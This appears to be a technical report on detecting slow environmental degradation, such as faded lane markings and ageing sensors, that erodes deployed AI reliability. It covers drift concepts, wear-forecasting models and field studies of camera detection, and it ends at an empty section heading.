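# Detecting slow environmental degradation that erodes the reliability of deployed AI

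## What is slow environmental degradation, and why does it go unnoticed?

Slow environmental degradation is the gradual physical worsening of the surroundings and sensors that a deployed AI system relies on. For example, a car with lane-keeping assist uses a camera to detect the painted lines and steers to stay between them. Suppose the software never changes, but over three years tyres and snowploughs wear the lines to a grey only slightly lighter than the asphalt. The car still holds its lane on most trips, but one wet evening in the third year it follows a tar seam instead. Nothing in the car has broken, and on a freshly painted track the software would perform as well as ever.

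Lane keeping assist in production cars sometimes fails on worn roads. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 200 hours of driving in Florida and some 80 hours from volunteers in over 30 regions. It counts as a failure any moment when a car strayed more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre or the system switched itself off. On flat, gently curving roads with visible lines, cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre. The main single factors in the failures were faded markings, low contrast between paint and pavement, and sharp curves. In one recording, on a pale road with white lines, the car swung 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left as a large truck passed on the left, and the driver took over. The study compares roads in different conditions and does not follow one road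 as it wears. It also measures lane position with a camera-based program, openpilot, so its measurements may be less accurate where the paint is worst.

### Degradation, drift and decline

Three different things happen in the example. **Degradation** is physical deterioration, such as fading paint or an ageing camera. **Drift** is statistical change over time in the data a deployed system receives, or in the relation between that data and the right answers. **Decline** is loss of the system's own performance. On the worn road, the fading paint changes the images, which makes the steering worse, but each of the three can also occur without the others.

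An environment can degrade without causing drift in an AI system's inputs or decline in its performance. Road paint, for example, contains glass beads that reflect headlight light back towards the driver, and the beads can wear away while the line still looks intact by day. A shuttle that runs only in daylight keeps receiving the same images.

Data can drift even when no equipment wears out. A bus company, for example, may extend its routes into a district with different streets. Using a system can also change its data. If a hospital gives extra care to the patients its model flags as likely to return, it changes which patients return. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes this mechanism from outside causes. Drift is not always harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measured the accuracy of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, before and after a shift in 14 datasets.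 A drop of less than about 4.8 percentage points could have been sampling noise, and seven of the shifts caused no larger drop. In one of those seven, a dataset on adult incomes, the model was more accurate on the shifted data. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its harm. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), on forecasting models, cites several studies in which the size of a shift did not track the error, and one that found a correlation above 0.60 across datasets.

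An AI system can also become less reliable when its surroundings and incoming data stay the same. In March 2023, developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API reported that it had begun to follow instructions differently, though OpenAI had announced no update. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the change came to light through posts on a developer forum about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert fired.

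The literature does not distinguish between these terms. For example, the title of *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) uses "degradation" for what this report calls decline.

### Two kinds of drift, and the shapes they take

An input *X*, such as a camera image, has a **label** *y*, the verified right answer, such as the true position of the lane edge. Their joint distribution is P(*X*, *y*) = P(*X*) × P(*y* | *X*), so drift can occur in either factor.

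**Covariate shift** is a change in P(*X*) that leaves P(*y* | *X*) unchanged, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. When lane paint fades slightly, for example, the images grow paler but the line still marks the lane edge. *CaDrift* (2026) uses the example of weather, which changes how a car looks in an image but not what counts as a car. **Concept drift** is a change in P(*y* | *X*), so that the same input now has a different right answer. For example, if a road agency moves the lanes during roadworks and grinds off the old lines, it may leave pale scars in the asphalt that look like faded lane markings but no longer mark the lane edge.

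| Term | What changes | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | P(*X*, *y*), by any route | concept drift, dataset shift, distribution drift |
| Covariate shift | P(*X*) only | virtual drift, sampling shift, feature change |
| Concept drift | P(*y* given *X*) | real drift, actual drift, conditional shift |

The first row is the most likely to mislead. *Learning under Concept Drift*, a widely used review by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, including covariate shift.

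Heavy wear can turn covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, into a change in what the inputs indicate. An image of bare asphalt once came mostly from unmarked roads, but after enough wear it also comes from marked ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in a music service that predicts which customers will leave. A fault in the data pipeline records many active customers as having zero activity, so zero activity often no longer indicates that a customer is about to leave, although no customer has changed. A standard method that assumes pure covariate shift estimated the model's score with an average error of 0.01 when customers really had changed their behaviour. Under the pipeline fault its error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had happened.

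Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish sudden drift from two slow forms, gradual and incremental, and from recurrent drift. A stone that chips the lens causes sudden drift. In gradual drift, old and new conditions coexist while the new ones take over, as when an agency resurfaces its network road by road. In incremental drift, the conditions themselves change through intermediate states, as when paint fades. Recurrent drift includes seasonal changes such as snow cover, low winter sun and wet leaves. These changes make wear harder to detect, because a year's loss of contrast can be smaller than the difference in contrast between June and December.

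*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) formally defines drift as gradual when the distribution moves by no more than a set amount μ in any period of length ν. Anyone who compares each period only with the one before will therefore never find a difference above μ, even though the total change after *n* periods can approach *n* × μ.

### The conditions behind a test result

Engineers describe where a system should work with its **operational design domain**, the conditions it was designed for and is approved to operate in. The idea comes from the car industry. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency extends it to any AI-based system, and such a domain only ever approximates real conditions.

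An operational design domain for lane keeping might list motorways, daylight and marked lanes without specifying how clear the markings must be. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, an industry standard for writing such domains. The restrictive mode excludes any condition the text does not mention, and the permissive mode includes it. If the text does not mention wear, the mode therefore determines whether a faded road is inside the domain. Volvo Cars' *Lane Keeping Aid limitations* addresses wear indirectly by recommending that drivers switch the function off on roads with "indistinct or no lane markings", but the driver has to judge what is indistinct. Even a careful list may miss the point at which the software struggles, since, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the limits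 of a domain do not always coincide with the limits of the data a model can handle. A motorway in daylight could therefore remain inside the domain after its markings have become too faded for the model.

Tests have the same gaps. The *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026), from the European car-safety rating body Euro NCAP, calls for a dry, uniform surface, lines that conform to a UN regulation, and more than 2,000 lux of daylight. Manufacturers can earn further points for robustness to variations, including rain, fog, darkness, low sun, and lines of different colour, width, type or radius. The list doesn't include worn lines, so a good score doesn't show how well a car handles them.

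Reliability depends as much on the mix of conditions as on their range. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%. Similarly, if a system recognised 95% of fresh road lines and 85% of worn ones, its accuracy would fall from 94% to 86% as worn roads grew from a tenth of the network to nine tenths, even if the software never changed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence no longer holds once conditions materially change. Fading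 paint changes conditions gradually, so there is no obvious date to test again.

### Why the loss stays silent

A faded lane line doesn't trigger an error message the way a dead camera does, because the system still returns an answer. Classifiers of the kind Wiesbrock describes assign probabilities to the candidate outputs and always return the most probable one. Where lines disappeared at ramps and merges, Wang and colleagues found that some cars mistook another line for the missing one. Monitoring only error messages and response times misses these mistakes. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the case of a travel assistant that, after a quiet update, sometimes ignores its instruction to recommend non-stop flights first. No error appears, and the fault lasts for weeks before anyone identifies the pattern. The model's own confidence is a weak safeguard, since uncertainty estimates can also become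 unreliable under drift. Lane keeping is one of the better cases because the cars in the Florida study grade their detection internally, from none through blurred to clear. These grades provide evidence of worn paint, but they help only if somebody collects them.

People also adapt. A driver who feels the car wander corrects the steering and forgets about it. If it happens often, the driver switches the system off. In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, Deylen, Terrell and colleagues report that ANCAP, the Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP, received many complaints from drivers about these systems. A Euro NCAP official also conceded to the motoring outlet WhichCar that drivers often turn lane-keeping functions off. The complaints concern harsh or unwanted steering more than worn paint, so they are evidence that drivers switch the systems off, but not that faded markings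 are the reason. Either way, a system that is off logs no failures. If drivers follow Volvo's advice, the worst roads also drop out of the data, which makes the average for the remaining roads look better.

An average can hide a local decline even when it includes every mile driven. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month with one lane-keeping failure per 10,000 miles, or 100 a month. If the failure rate rises tenfold on one worn road that carries 2% of those miles, the fleet's total rises to 118. Chance alone typically moves a monthly count of 100 by about ten in either direction, so few people would find 118 odd. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, similarly cautions that global drift measures may obscure changes in small, high-risk parts of the data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses this problem with tests for performance losses above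 a set size in any subgroup that makes up more than a set share of cases.

Software updates also hide degradation. Suppose wear on a road network raises cars' failure rate there by 10% a year, and each year's update cuts it by 10%. After three years the rate is (1.1 × 0.9)³, or about 97% of its starting value, so the failure rate doesn't reveal the wear. Without the updates, it would have risen by a third. The effect of the wear appears once updates stop, for instance when the maker no longer supports an older model. Pan and colleagues count a software change as a repair, which implies that records from before and after it describe different systems. Deylen and colleagues, whose tests ran from 2019 to 2024, expected that some of the cars had since received updates, so the measured performance might be out of date, though they thought their general findings would stand.

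Comparing the system's answers with the correct ones would show whether it has degraded, but the correct answers arrive late or never. Leest and colleagues note that in commerce, fraud may need an investigation or a chargeback to confirm it, and a loan default appears months after the decision to lend. On the road, nobody routinely measures the true position of the lane edge, and a driver's steering correction is a rough substitute because drivers also steer around potholes. Deployers therefore tend to watch the inputs for drift, a proxy that Leest and colleagues describe as only weakly related to actual loss of performance.

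### Provider, deployer and infrastructure owner

Three parties hold the evidence that could reveal slow degradation. The **provider** develops the AI system or places it on the market, and has the test results and release history. The **deployer** uses the system in its own operations, as a taxi fleet or a hospital does, and receives the complaints. The **infrastructure owner** maintains the surroundings. A road agency, for example, knows when it last painted a line. One company may fill two of these roles, as when a robotaxi firm builds and runs its own cars. A family car has a driver but no deployer in this sense.

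Under OpenODD, the manufacturer must supply a defined operational design domain, and the operator must keep use of the system within it. Neither duty involves the road agency, although its maintenance budget determines how long a road stays inside the domain. Some road research has begun to address road agencies directly. For example, *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, a US report, examines how well camera systems track different markings and recommends improvements to the markings so that lane centring and similar features work reliably.

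## How can the wear of roads and sensors be forecast?

Reliability engineers forecast wear by measuring the same condition repeatedly, fitting a curve to the readings, and working out when the curve will reach a limit. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, use the example of a tyre whose tread gets shallower until the tyre is no longer safe. Nothing snaps at that moment, so engineers call it a soft failure. If *D*(*t*) is the wear that has built up by time *t*, and *D*₀ is the limit, the failure time is

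*T* = min{*t* : *D*(*t*) ≥ *D*₀},

the first moment at which wear reaches the limit. Engineers can estimate *T* from units that have not yet failed, which helps when failures are rare. But somebody has to choose *D*₀, and a different limit on the same curves can give very different lifetimes.

The usual measure of wear in road markings is **retroreflectivity**, the amount of light from headlights that a marking returns towards the driver, in millicandela per square metre per lux. It falls as the marking wears, and the marking counts as failed when it first drops to a set limit.

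### A worked forecast

Suppose a white edge line reads 300 when new and 190 after 12 months. A road agency wants to know when it will reach 100, the minimum that Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues (2009) applied to white paint in *Pavement Marking Performance Analysis*, a study for North Carolina's transport department. Exponential decay assumes that the line loses the same share of its remaining retroreflectivity every month:

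*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ exp(−*kt*)

The two readings give *k* = ln(300/190)/12 = 0.038 per month, a loss of just under 4% a month. The line reaches a limit *L* after ln(*R*₀/*L*)/*k* months. For a limit of 100, that is ln(3)/0.038, or about 29 months.

Other curves pass through the same two readings. A straight line loses 110 a year and reaches 100 in month 22. A curve that flattens towards a floor of 50 reaches 100 in month 33. A third reading at month 20 would help to rule out the straight line, which predicts 117 where the exponential predicts 140. It would hardly distinguish the exponential from the flattening curve, which predicts 145.

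Measurement error turns the forecast date into a range. If the 12-month reading could be 5% too high or too low, the exponential reaches 100 between months 26 and 32. Another reading at month 24, with the same 5% error, narrows the range to months 27 to 30 because the forecast then covers less time. Real errors can be larger. Rasdorf and colleagues found that yellow centre lines usually read 20 to 50 higher, and in one case 95 higher, in the direction the paint truck had driven than in the opposite direction. An agency that measured in opposite directions in successive years could mistake this difference for wear.

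The interval widens further when an agency applies one rate to a whole network, because wear differs between sites. The North Carolina team measured 25 rural two-lane roads four times between November 2007 and May 2009, after crews had painted them all in the same autumn. The loss on white edge lines ranged from 38 to 108 a year, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the average. If *k* in the example also varies by a quarter either way, the line reaches 100 between months 23 and 38, and roughly a third of roads would fall outside that range. If the team's fitted lines are extended to 100, the first road reaches that level after 500 days and the last after 1,579 days.

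Statisticians put both sources of uncertainty into one formula, the general path model:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *D*(*t*ᵢⱼ; *α*, *β*ᵢ) + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th reading at site *i*, *α* represents the features shared by all sites, *β*ᵢ those specific to site *i*, and *ε*ᵢⱼ the measurement error. For a site without readings, the forecast is the average curve with a wide interval. Each new reading then moves the forecast towards the site's own curve.

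Rasdorf and colleagues tested how much this helps by fitting three models to the first three rounds of readings and predicting the fourth on the 23 roads that still had their original paint. One straight line for all roads had a typical error of about 50. Adding each road's first reading reduced the error only to 45, while giving each road its own line reduced it to 22. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) accepts methods for maintaining markings that base service life on either historical data or monitored markings.

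### When the wear itself is random

A general path model gives each site a smooth curve and treats departures from it as error. Stochastic process models instead treat the wear itself as random, so uncertainty grows over time.

The **Wiener process** suits readings that fluctuate around a trend:

*X*(*t*) = *vt* + *σB*(*t*)

*X* is the wear since new, *v* its average rate, and *B* a random path whose change over any period has mean zero and variance equal to the length of the period. (Statisticians call *v* the "drift", which is unrelated to drift in an AI system's data.) The time when wear first reaches *D*₀ follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, a right-skewed bell shape, with mean *D*₀/*v* and variance *D*₀*σ*²/*v*³. For the example line, the engineer can measure wear as the fall in the logarithm of retroreflectivity, so *D*₀ is ln(3) and *v* is 0.038 per month. If random variation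 moves the reading by about 3% in a typical month, the mean crossing time is still 29 months, with a standard deviation of about four.

Marking data do fluctuate in this way. For example, one North Carolina edge line measured 320 after 226 days and 323 after 424 days. According to *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026), the Wiener process can also describe the overall trend of wear that only accumulates, if the average rate dominates the fluctuations. *LAST-RAG* (2026), which is about choosing between degradation models, recommends the Wiener process for noisy indicators that do not move strictly in one direction.

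The **gamma process** suits damage that cannot reverse, such as scratches on a lens or glass beads lost from paint. The wear added between times *s* and *t* follows a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values:

*X*(*t*) − *X*(*s*) ~ Gamma(shape *a*(*t* − *s*), scale *b*)

The average wear per unit of time is *ab*. Since the basic model assumes that wear never decreases, a unit has failed by time *t* exactly when its wear at *t* is at or above the limit *D*₀. The probability of failure by *t* is therefore 1 − *G*(*D*₀; *at*, *b*), where *G* is the cumulative gamma distribution. A single reading lower than the one before contradicts the model, even if the instrument caused the drop. *Online Bayesian prediction of remaining useful life for gamma degradation process* (2022) mentions extensions that allow for measurement error, outside influences and differences between units.

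The choice between these processes may matter less than the effort of fitting one. Clark and colleagues compared the Wiener and gamma processes with a third, the inverse Gaussian process, on one dataset and found no clear evidence favoring any of the three. They recommend general path models in most cases, because it is easier to include physical knowledge and changing conditions in them. Process models are better when random variation is large, because a general path model may then give intervals that are too narrow.

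A **Markov model** suits condition that exists only as grades, such as an inspector's notes or the detection grades that some cars record for lane lines. Suppose an inspector grades lines as clear, worn or gone every six months. Between inspections, 30% of clear lines become worn and 40% of worn lines disappear. These chances form a table **P**, and multiplying the starting shares *p*₀ by it once per inspection gives the shares after *n* inspections:

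*p*ₙ = *p*₀**P**ⁿ

After two years, 24% of lines that began clear are still clear, 33% are worn and 43% are gone. The average line lasts 1/0.3 + 1/0.4 = 5.8 inspections, or about 35 months. This method needs only the lines' grades, but it assumes that a line's chance of getting worse depends on its present grade and not on how long it has had that grade. The method therefore treats a line that became worn last month as equally likely to disappear as one that has been worn for three years.

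When the risk of failure grows with age, engineers often use the Weibull curve. It gives the share of units surviving to time *t* as exp[−(*t*/*η*)^*β*], and a *β* above 1 means the risk is rising. *Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity Inspection Data* (Sathyanarayanan, Shankar and Donnell, 2008) fits such a model to water-based paints on a test road in Pennsylvania. It treats the lifetimes as interval data, meaning the records show that a marking failed between two inspections, not exactly when.

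### How fast markings wear

On the 25 North Carolina roads, the brightness of white edge lines averaged 303 about two months after painting and 184 about 18 months later. The fitted loss was 75 a year for white lines and 25 a year for yellow centre lines, which started at less than half the brightness. The average white line would reach 100 after 1,025 days, or about 34 months, but this is an extrapolation because the readings stop at around 600 days.

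Snowploughs can matter as much as time. Mull (2011), in *Paint Pavement Marking Performance Prediction Model*, analysed 165 painted segments covering about 490 miles in the same state and arrived at this formula:

*R* = 65.5 + 0.72*R*₀ − 2.55*m* − 3.22*s* − 0.0005*A*

Here *m* is age in months, *s* the number of times ploughs have cleared the road, and *A* the number of vehicles per day. One clearing wears a line more than a month of ordinary ageing does. By this formula, a line on a road with 4,000 vehicles a day falls from 220 to 100 in 48 months without snow, and in 23 months with ten clearings a year. The 48-month figure is well beyond the two years of data on which the formula is based.

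An earlier version, which Mull fitted to 80% of the data, had an average error of 14% on the remaining 20%. The final formula had an average error of 13% on a 1,955-foot stretch of road in Ohio. This is encouraging for use elsewhere, but the test covered only one road and one winter. Traffic has a small effect in the formula, perhaps because North Carolina uses paint only on roads with up to 4,000 vehicles a day and other materials on busier ones.

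Estimates differ even within one state. Mull's formula gives a loss of 31 a year from age alone, well under half of what Rasdorf and colleagues found for white lines. The formula does not distinguish white lines from yellow ones, which wear more slowly, and this may explain part of the gap.

Brighter road markings lose more retroreflectivity, at least in absolute terms. In *A Pavement Marking Inventory and Retroreflectivity Condition Assessment Method Using Mobile LiDAR*, Hou, Remache-Patino and Ai (2025) used a vehicle-mounted laser scanner to survey 18 stretches of Massachusetts highway three times, six months apart. The table gives the average loss between surveys.

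| Material | Typical value when new | Loss from below 100 | Loss from 100–200 | Loss from above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyurea | 300–400 | about 10 | about 30 | more than 50 |
| Epoxy | 400–600 | about 10 | about 30 | more than 100 |
| Thermoplastic | 300–400 | about 30 | no observations | more than 100 |
| Preformed tape | 500–600 | about 10 | 10–20 | more than 100 |

All four materials tended to level off at around 50, which favours a flattening curve over a straight line. It is very difficult to forecast when a material will reach 50, because the curve is almost flat there and a small error in the reading moves the forecast date by many months.

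Readings from the first weeks are also misleading. Hou and colleagues followed three new installations that started above 600 and lost 25% to 30% a month over three months. At that pace a marking would fall from 600 to 100 in five or six months, but the team expected an early drop like this while the reflective material settles into its binder. North Carolina's first readings came about two months after painting, so they may have missed a similar phase, which could be why a straight line fitted them well.

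The largest dataset comes from test sites where a national programme lays strips of marking across the lane. Idris, Mousa and Hassan (2024), in *Modeling retroreflectivity degradation of pavement markings across the US*, used 49,632 readings of 517 products from eight such sites in Minnesota, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Florida, taken over 36 months. They trained a chain of small neural networks, each taking the previous forecast as an input. Apart from the previous value, snowfall influenced the predictions most, followed by traffic.

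On readings held back from training, the networks explained between 55% and 94% of the variation, and accuracy generally fell as the forecasts reached further ahead and errors accumulated. The readings were split at random, so strips of the same product could appear in both the training and held-out sets, which probably makes the networks look more accurate than they are. For one product that started at 329, the forecast fell below 100 between months 27 and 33.

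### How fast sensors wear

Comparable long series for car cameras and lidar windows are hard to find. Clark and colleagues describe the closest well-documented case, a laboratory test of 15 telecommunications lasers, which need more and more current to keep the same light output as they age. A laser counts as failed when its current has risen by 10%. Each laser's current rose at its own nearly constant rate, so its lifetime is 10% divided by that rate. A laser whose current rises by 2.5% per 1,000 hours lasts 4,000 hours. The spread of rates across the 15 lasers gives the spread of lifetimes. Lidar also depends on lasers, but on a car they face vibration and temperature swings that a laboratory test leaves out.

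For parts exposed to the weather, age is a poor clock. Clark and colleagues also report on 36 specimens of an organic coating that researchers exposed outdoors in Maryland at different times between 2002 and 2006. Instruments recorded ultraviolet light, temperature and humidity. The model adds up the damage from each factor as it accrues:

*D*(*t*) = *β*₀ + Σ ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*x*(*τ*)) d*τ*

where *x* is the level of one factor at each moment, *f* turns that level into a rate of damage, and the sum runs over all the factors. For specimens that started within one 30-day window, the model predicts that most fail after 50 to 150 days of exposure. The coated surface of a camera lens would need the same treatment, so two cars of the same age, one parked in a garage and one in the sun, should have different forecasts.

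Manufacturers cannot wait ten years for a part to age, so they heat it to speed up the process. In another of the paper's cases, engineers tested a radio-frequency power amplifier, a type of component also used in radars, at 150, 195 and 237°C for about six months, although it normally runs at 80°C. They defined failure as a loss of half a decibel of output power. They then used the Arrhenius relation to translate the results to 80°C. In this relation, the speed of a chemical process rises exponentially with temperature, by an amount that depends on the activation energy of the process.

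The conversion from test time to service time is very sensitive to the activation energy. At 0.7 electronvolts, a part at 195°C ages about 285 times as fast as one at 80°C, so six months of testing represents about 140 years of use. At 0.5 electronvolts, the part ages only 57 times as fast, and the same test represents 28 years.

Wiping a camera window removes dirt but not scratches, so forecasts need to separate the two. Paint has the same problem to a lesser degree. A single curve fitted to both will make a week without washing look like permanent wear, or a car wash look like a repair. It is better to track soiling separately and to measure wear just after cleaning, when a gamma process is a reasonable model for the remaining damage.

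### What the curves cannot foresee

All these models assume that the process behind past readings continues, but maintenance breaks that assumption. Two of the 25 North Carolina roads dropped out of the study because crews had resurfaced and repainted them by the third round, about 15 months after the original painting. Their fitted lines would not have reached 100 until about 1,100 days. They had also started out brighter than average, with first readings of 333 and 368. If nobody records such a repainting, the old and new readings merge into one curve that is too flat, and the next forecast date is too late.

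Roadworks can also move a lane, so that a line in perfect condition marks the wrong place. Paint-wear curves can't predict this, so the information has to come from the agency's works schedule. The wear trend can also break when a stone cracks a lens or when the paint supplier or crew changes. Four crews with different trucks painted the North Carolina roads, and the researchers believed that paint thickness differed as a result.

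Forecasters can predict that some events will happen but not how often. Mull's formula depends on the number of future snowplough clearings, which nobody knows in advance. A forecaster can run the formula for a mild, an average and a harsh winter and report all three dates, since a single date would hide this uncertainty.

### From worn paint to a failing system

A forecast of condition predicts AI failure only when somebody joins it to a second curve, which gives the system's performance at each level of condition. Let *f*(*c*) be the probability that the system misses a line in condition *c*, and let *p*ₜ(*c*) be the forecast distribution of condition across the network at time *t*. The expected miss rate is then

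*F*(*t*) = ∫ *f*(*c*) *p*ₜ(*c*) d*c*

Suppose a camera misses 1% of line sections at a retroreflectivity of 200, 2% at 150 and 10% at 100 (these numbers are invented). The example line reaches those levels at about months 11, 18 and 29, so its miss rate doubles in seven months and then rises fivefold over the next 11. An agency that forecasts only average condition will underestimate failures when condition varies between roads. If half the network is at 200 and half at 100, the average of 150 implies a miss rate of 2%, but the real rate is 5.5% because the worn half contributes nearly all the misses.

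Few studies measure both the condition of road markings and whether a car detects them. *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* (2021) did so in Norway, where researchers mounted a retroreflectometer on a car with a lane departure warning system and drove about 200 km. They fitted a logistic regression that estimates the probability of detection from the measured condition of the line. Its predictions of whether the car would detect the line were correct in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the road and the light. These scores don't show how well the model works on worn paint, because where a camera detects 95% of lines, a rule that always predicted detection would also be right 95% of the time.

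Without such a curve, the forecast date depends on a limit that road agencies chose for human drivers at night. The example line reaches 100 at month 29, but a camera may stop detecting it well before or after that. By day, detection may depend more on the line's contrast with the pavement than on the headlight light it reflects.

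## How worn must lane markings be before a vehicle stops seeing them?

No test has found a single level of wear at which vehicles stop detecting lane markings. On dry nights, the best evidence suggests that one Mobileye camera starts to detect markings less reliably when their retroreflectivity falls to between 55 and 100. By day, retroreflectivity is almost no help in predicting detection. In heavy rain at night, one lane departure warning system missed half the lines at a retroreflectivity of 104, about twice the minimum that US rules set for most roads.

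### What a camera needs by night and by day

On an unlit road at night, headlights supply nearly all the light, so a line's retroreflectivity largely determines how brightly it stands out from the dark pavement. By day, sunlight lights both the paint and the pavement, and the glass beads that make the line retroreflective hardly matter. Detection then depends on how much brighter the paint is than the pavement, so the same white line can be obvious on fresh asphalt and faint on pale concrete.

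**Contrast ratio** compares the brightness of a marking (*L*ₘ) with that of the surrounding pavement (*L*ₚ). Researchers calculate it in at least three ways: the simple ratio *L*ₘ/*L*ₚ, Weber contrast (*L*ₘ − *L*ₚ)/*L*ₚ, and Michelson contrast (*L*ₘ − *L*ₚ)/(*L*ₘ + *L*ₚ). A line three times as bright as the road scores 3, 2 and 0.5 on these measures, so a contrast limit is hard to interpret without knowing which formula it uses.

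Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, measured both effects on a German motorway. They drove a test car with a camera and a lidar over nine 100-metre segments four times, on a dry and a moist road by day and on a dry and a wet road at night. They labelled the markings in the images by hand and calculated how strongly each stood out.

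On the dry road at night, retroreflectivity explained 91% of the variation in camera contrast among flat white markings and 76% among structured markings, which have a raised texture that lets water drain. Weber contrast fell from 8.3 for a flat line with a retroreflectivity of 531 to 2.0 for one at 38. This relation disappeared in daylight. Flat lines at 296 and 38 had almost the same contrast by day (0.55 and 0.54), although the first had more than twice as much at night.

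The team also measured how much diffuse daylight each marking reflects towards a driver, the standard measure of daytime visibility. It did not predict daytime camera contrast either. The lowest value was 124, well above the 104 at which German guidelines recommend renewal, and the researchers suspect that all the lines were already as bright as the camera could record. The result therefore provides little evidence about lines whose daytime visibility has actually faded.

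Lidar uses its own laser light, so it depends on retroreflectivity day and night. On the dry road at night, lidar contrast for flat lines fell from 6.7 at a retroreflectivity of 531 to less than 0.2 at around 40, where the line was almost indistinguishable from the road. The study measures the quality of the raw image, so a production car might still find a line in a poor image or lose one in a good image. One of its authors works for a company that makes road markings.

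### A cut-off for dry nights

In *Impact of Road Marking Retroreflectivity on Machine Vision in Dry Conditions*, Babić, Babić and colleagues (2022) tested a complete detection system on real roads. They fitted a Mobileye 630 camera to a BMW and drove 120.8 km of rural road in Croatia on one dry, clear night in September 2020. A second vehicle measured the retroreflectivity of the white centre line. The Mobileye unit output a detection score from 0 (nothing) to 3 (high confidence) and the distance ahead over which it could follow the line. The team averaged both sets of readings over 2,150 intervals of 50 metres.

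Of the intervals with medium or high confidence, 95% had a retroreflectivity of at least 55. For high confidence alone, the cut-off was 88. These cut-offs describe only intervals that met the confidence level, so they don't mean that the camera detects 95% of lines at 55. Confidence was low or absent in 70% of the intervals below 55 and in 9% of those above it, so the camera can still miss a line above the cut-off and has a fair chance of detecting one below it.

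The cut-off of 55 is also based on little data. Only 294 intervals fell below it, and the retroreflectometer recorded zero in about 271 of those (12.6% of all intervals). That leaves about two dozen intervals with a worn but measurable line. The zeros are ambiguous too, because the camera still reported some view range in more than half of them, so the instrument may have missed the line there. The cut-off of 88 is based on more data, with about 160 intervals between zero and 88.

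Babić and colleagues recommend at least 100 at all times, to leave a margin for rain and glare. They tested one camera, on centre lines only, and three of the four roads had markings less than six months old. The Mobileye unit used an older generation of chip, so the figures apply better to that system than to a new car.

### What repainting changed in Connecticut

Repainting a road allows a cleaner test, because the road stays the same while the paint improves. Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024), in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, set out to compare eight production cars before, during and after repainting at 16 sites. Drivers from the testing organisation Consumer Reports filmed the dashboards, which show whether the car detects the lines, and the researchers tagged the videos by hand. Their main finding was that detection had no apparent relationship with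 the markings' retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast.

The data behind that finding are thin. A contractor's failure delayed the painting, the recorders often lost their GPS signal, and glare washed out many videos. The team analysed data from five of the eight cars and discarded about a third of the observations. It compared conditions before and after painting in detail on only one 4.84-mile stretch of Route 12, using one car by day and another at night.

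On that stretch, retroreflectivity rose from 50–100 to 150–200 on the centre line and 250–300 on the edge line. The cars' misses fell by half or more:

| Car and time | Left line missed, before | After | Right line missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 2, day | 11.4% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 4.9% |
| Vehicle 5, night | 9.1% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

The Route 12 result suggests that wear matters, and Shaon and colleagues agree that detection "seems to improve", but with only one run before and one after, the difference could be chance. The season also changed, from June to December and January. Repeated runs elsewhere differ by just as much. On Route 2A, Vehicle 5 missed the left line 6.1% of the time on a daytime run in June and 16.1% in August, with the same old paint. After that road was repainted, the car missed the right line more often by day than on either earlier run.

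Cars differed widely in how often they missed the same worn markings. In June 2022, before Route 12 was repainted, four cars drove the worn stretch by day. Vehicle 4 missed the left line 0.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Vehicle 1, 11.4% for Vehicle 2 and 21.5% for Vehicle 3. A road agency therefore could not assume that a wear limit suited to one of these cars would suit another.

Some of that spread may come from the dashboards themselves. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined about 11 hours of ordinary driving in 13 current production models from three makes, comparing the dashboard status with the confidence of a separate camera-based system and with the driver's steering. Because no one knows for certain when a marking is hard to detect, the study used a statistical model that treats all three signals as imperfect signs of that hidden state and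 estimates each signal's accuracy from how often the signals agree. The dashboard showed "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect, while the separate system had low confidence in 80% of them.

The model assumes that errors in the three signals are independent. If a sharp bend both causes errors in the separate system and makes the driver steer harder, the model may wrongly attribute these effects to poor markings and underestimate the dashboard's reliability. Even so, the result suggests that a study based on dashboards, like the one in Connecticut, probably missed many moments when the car had trouble detecting the lane.

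### What rain and glare do

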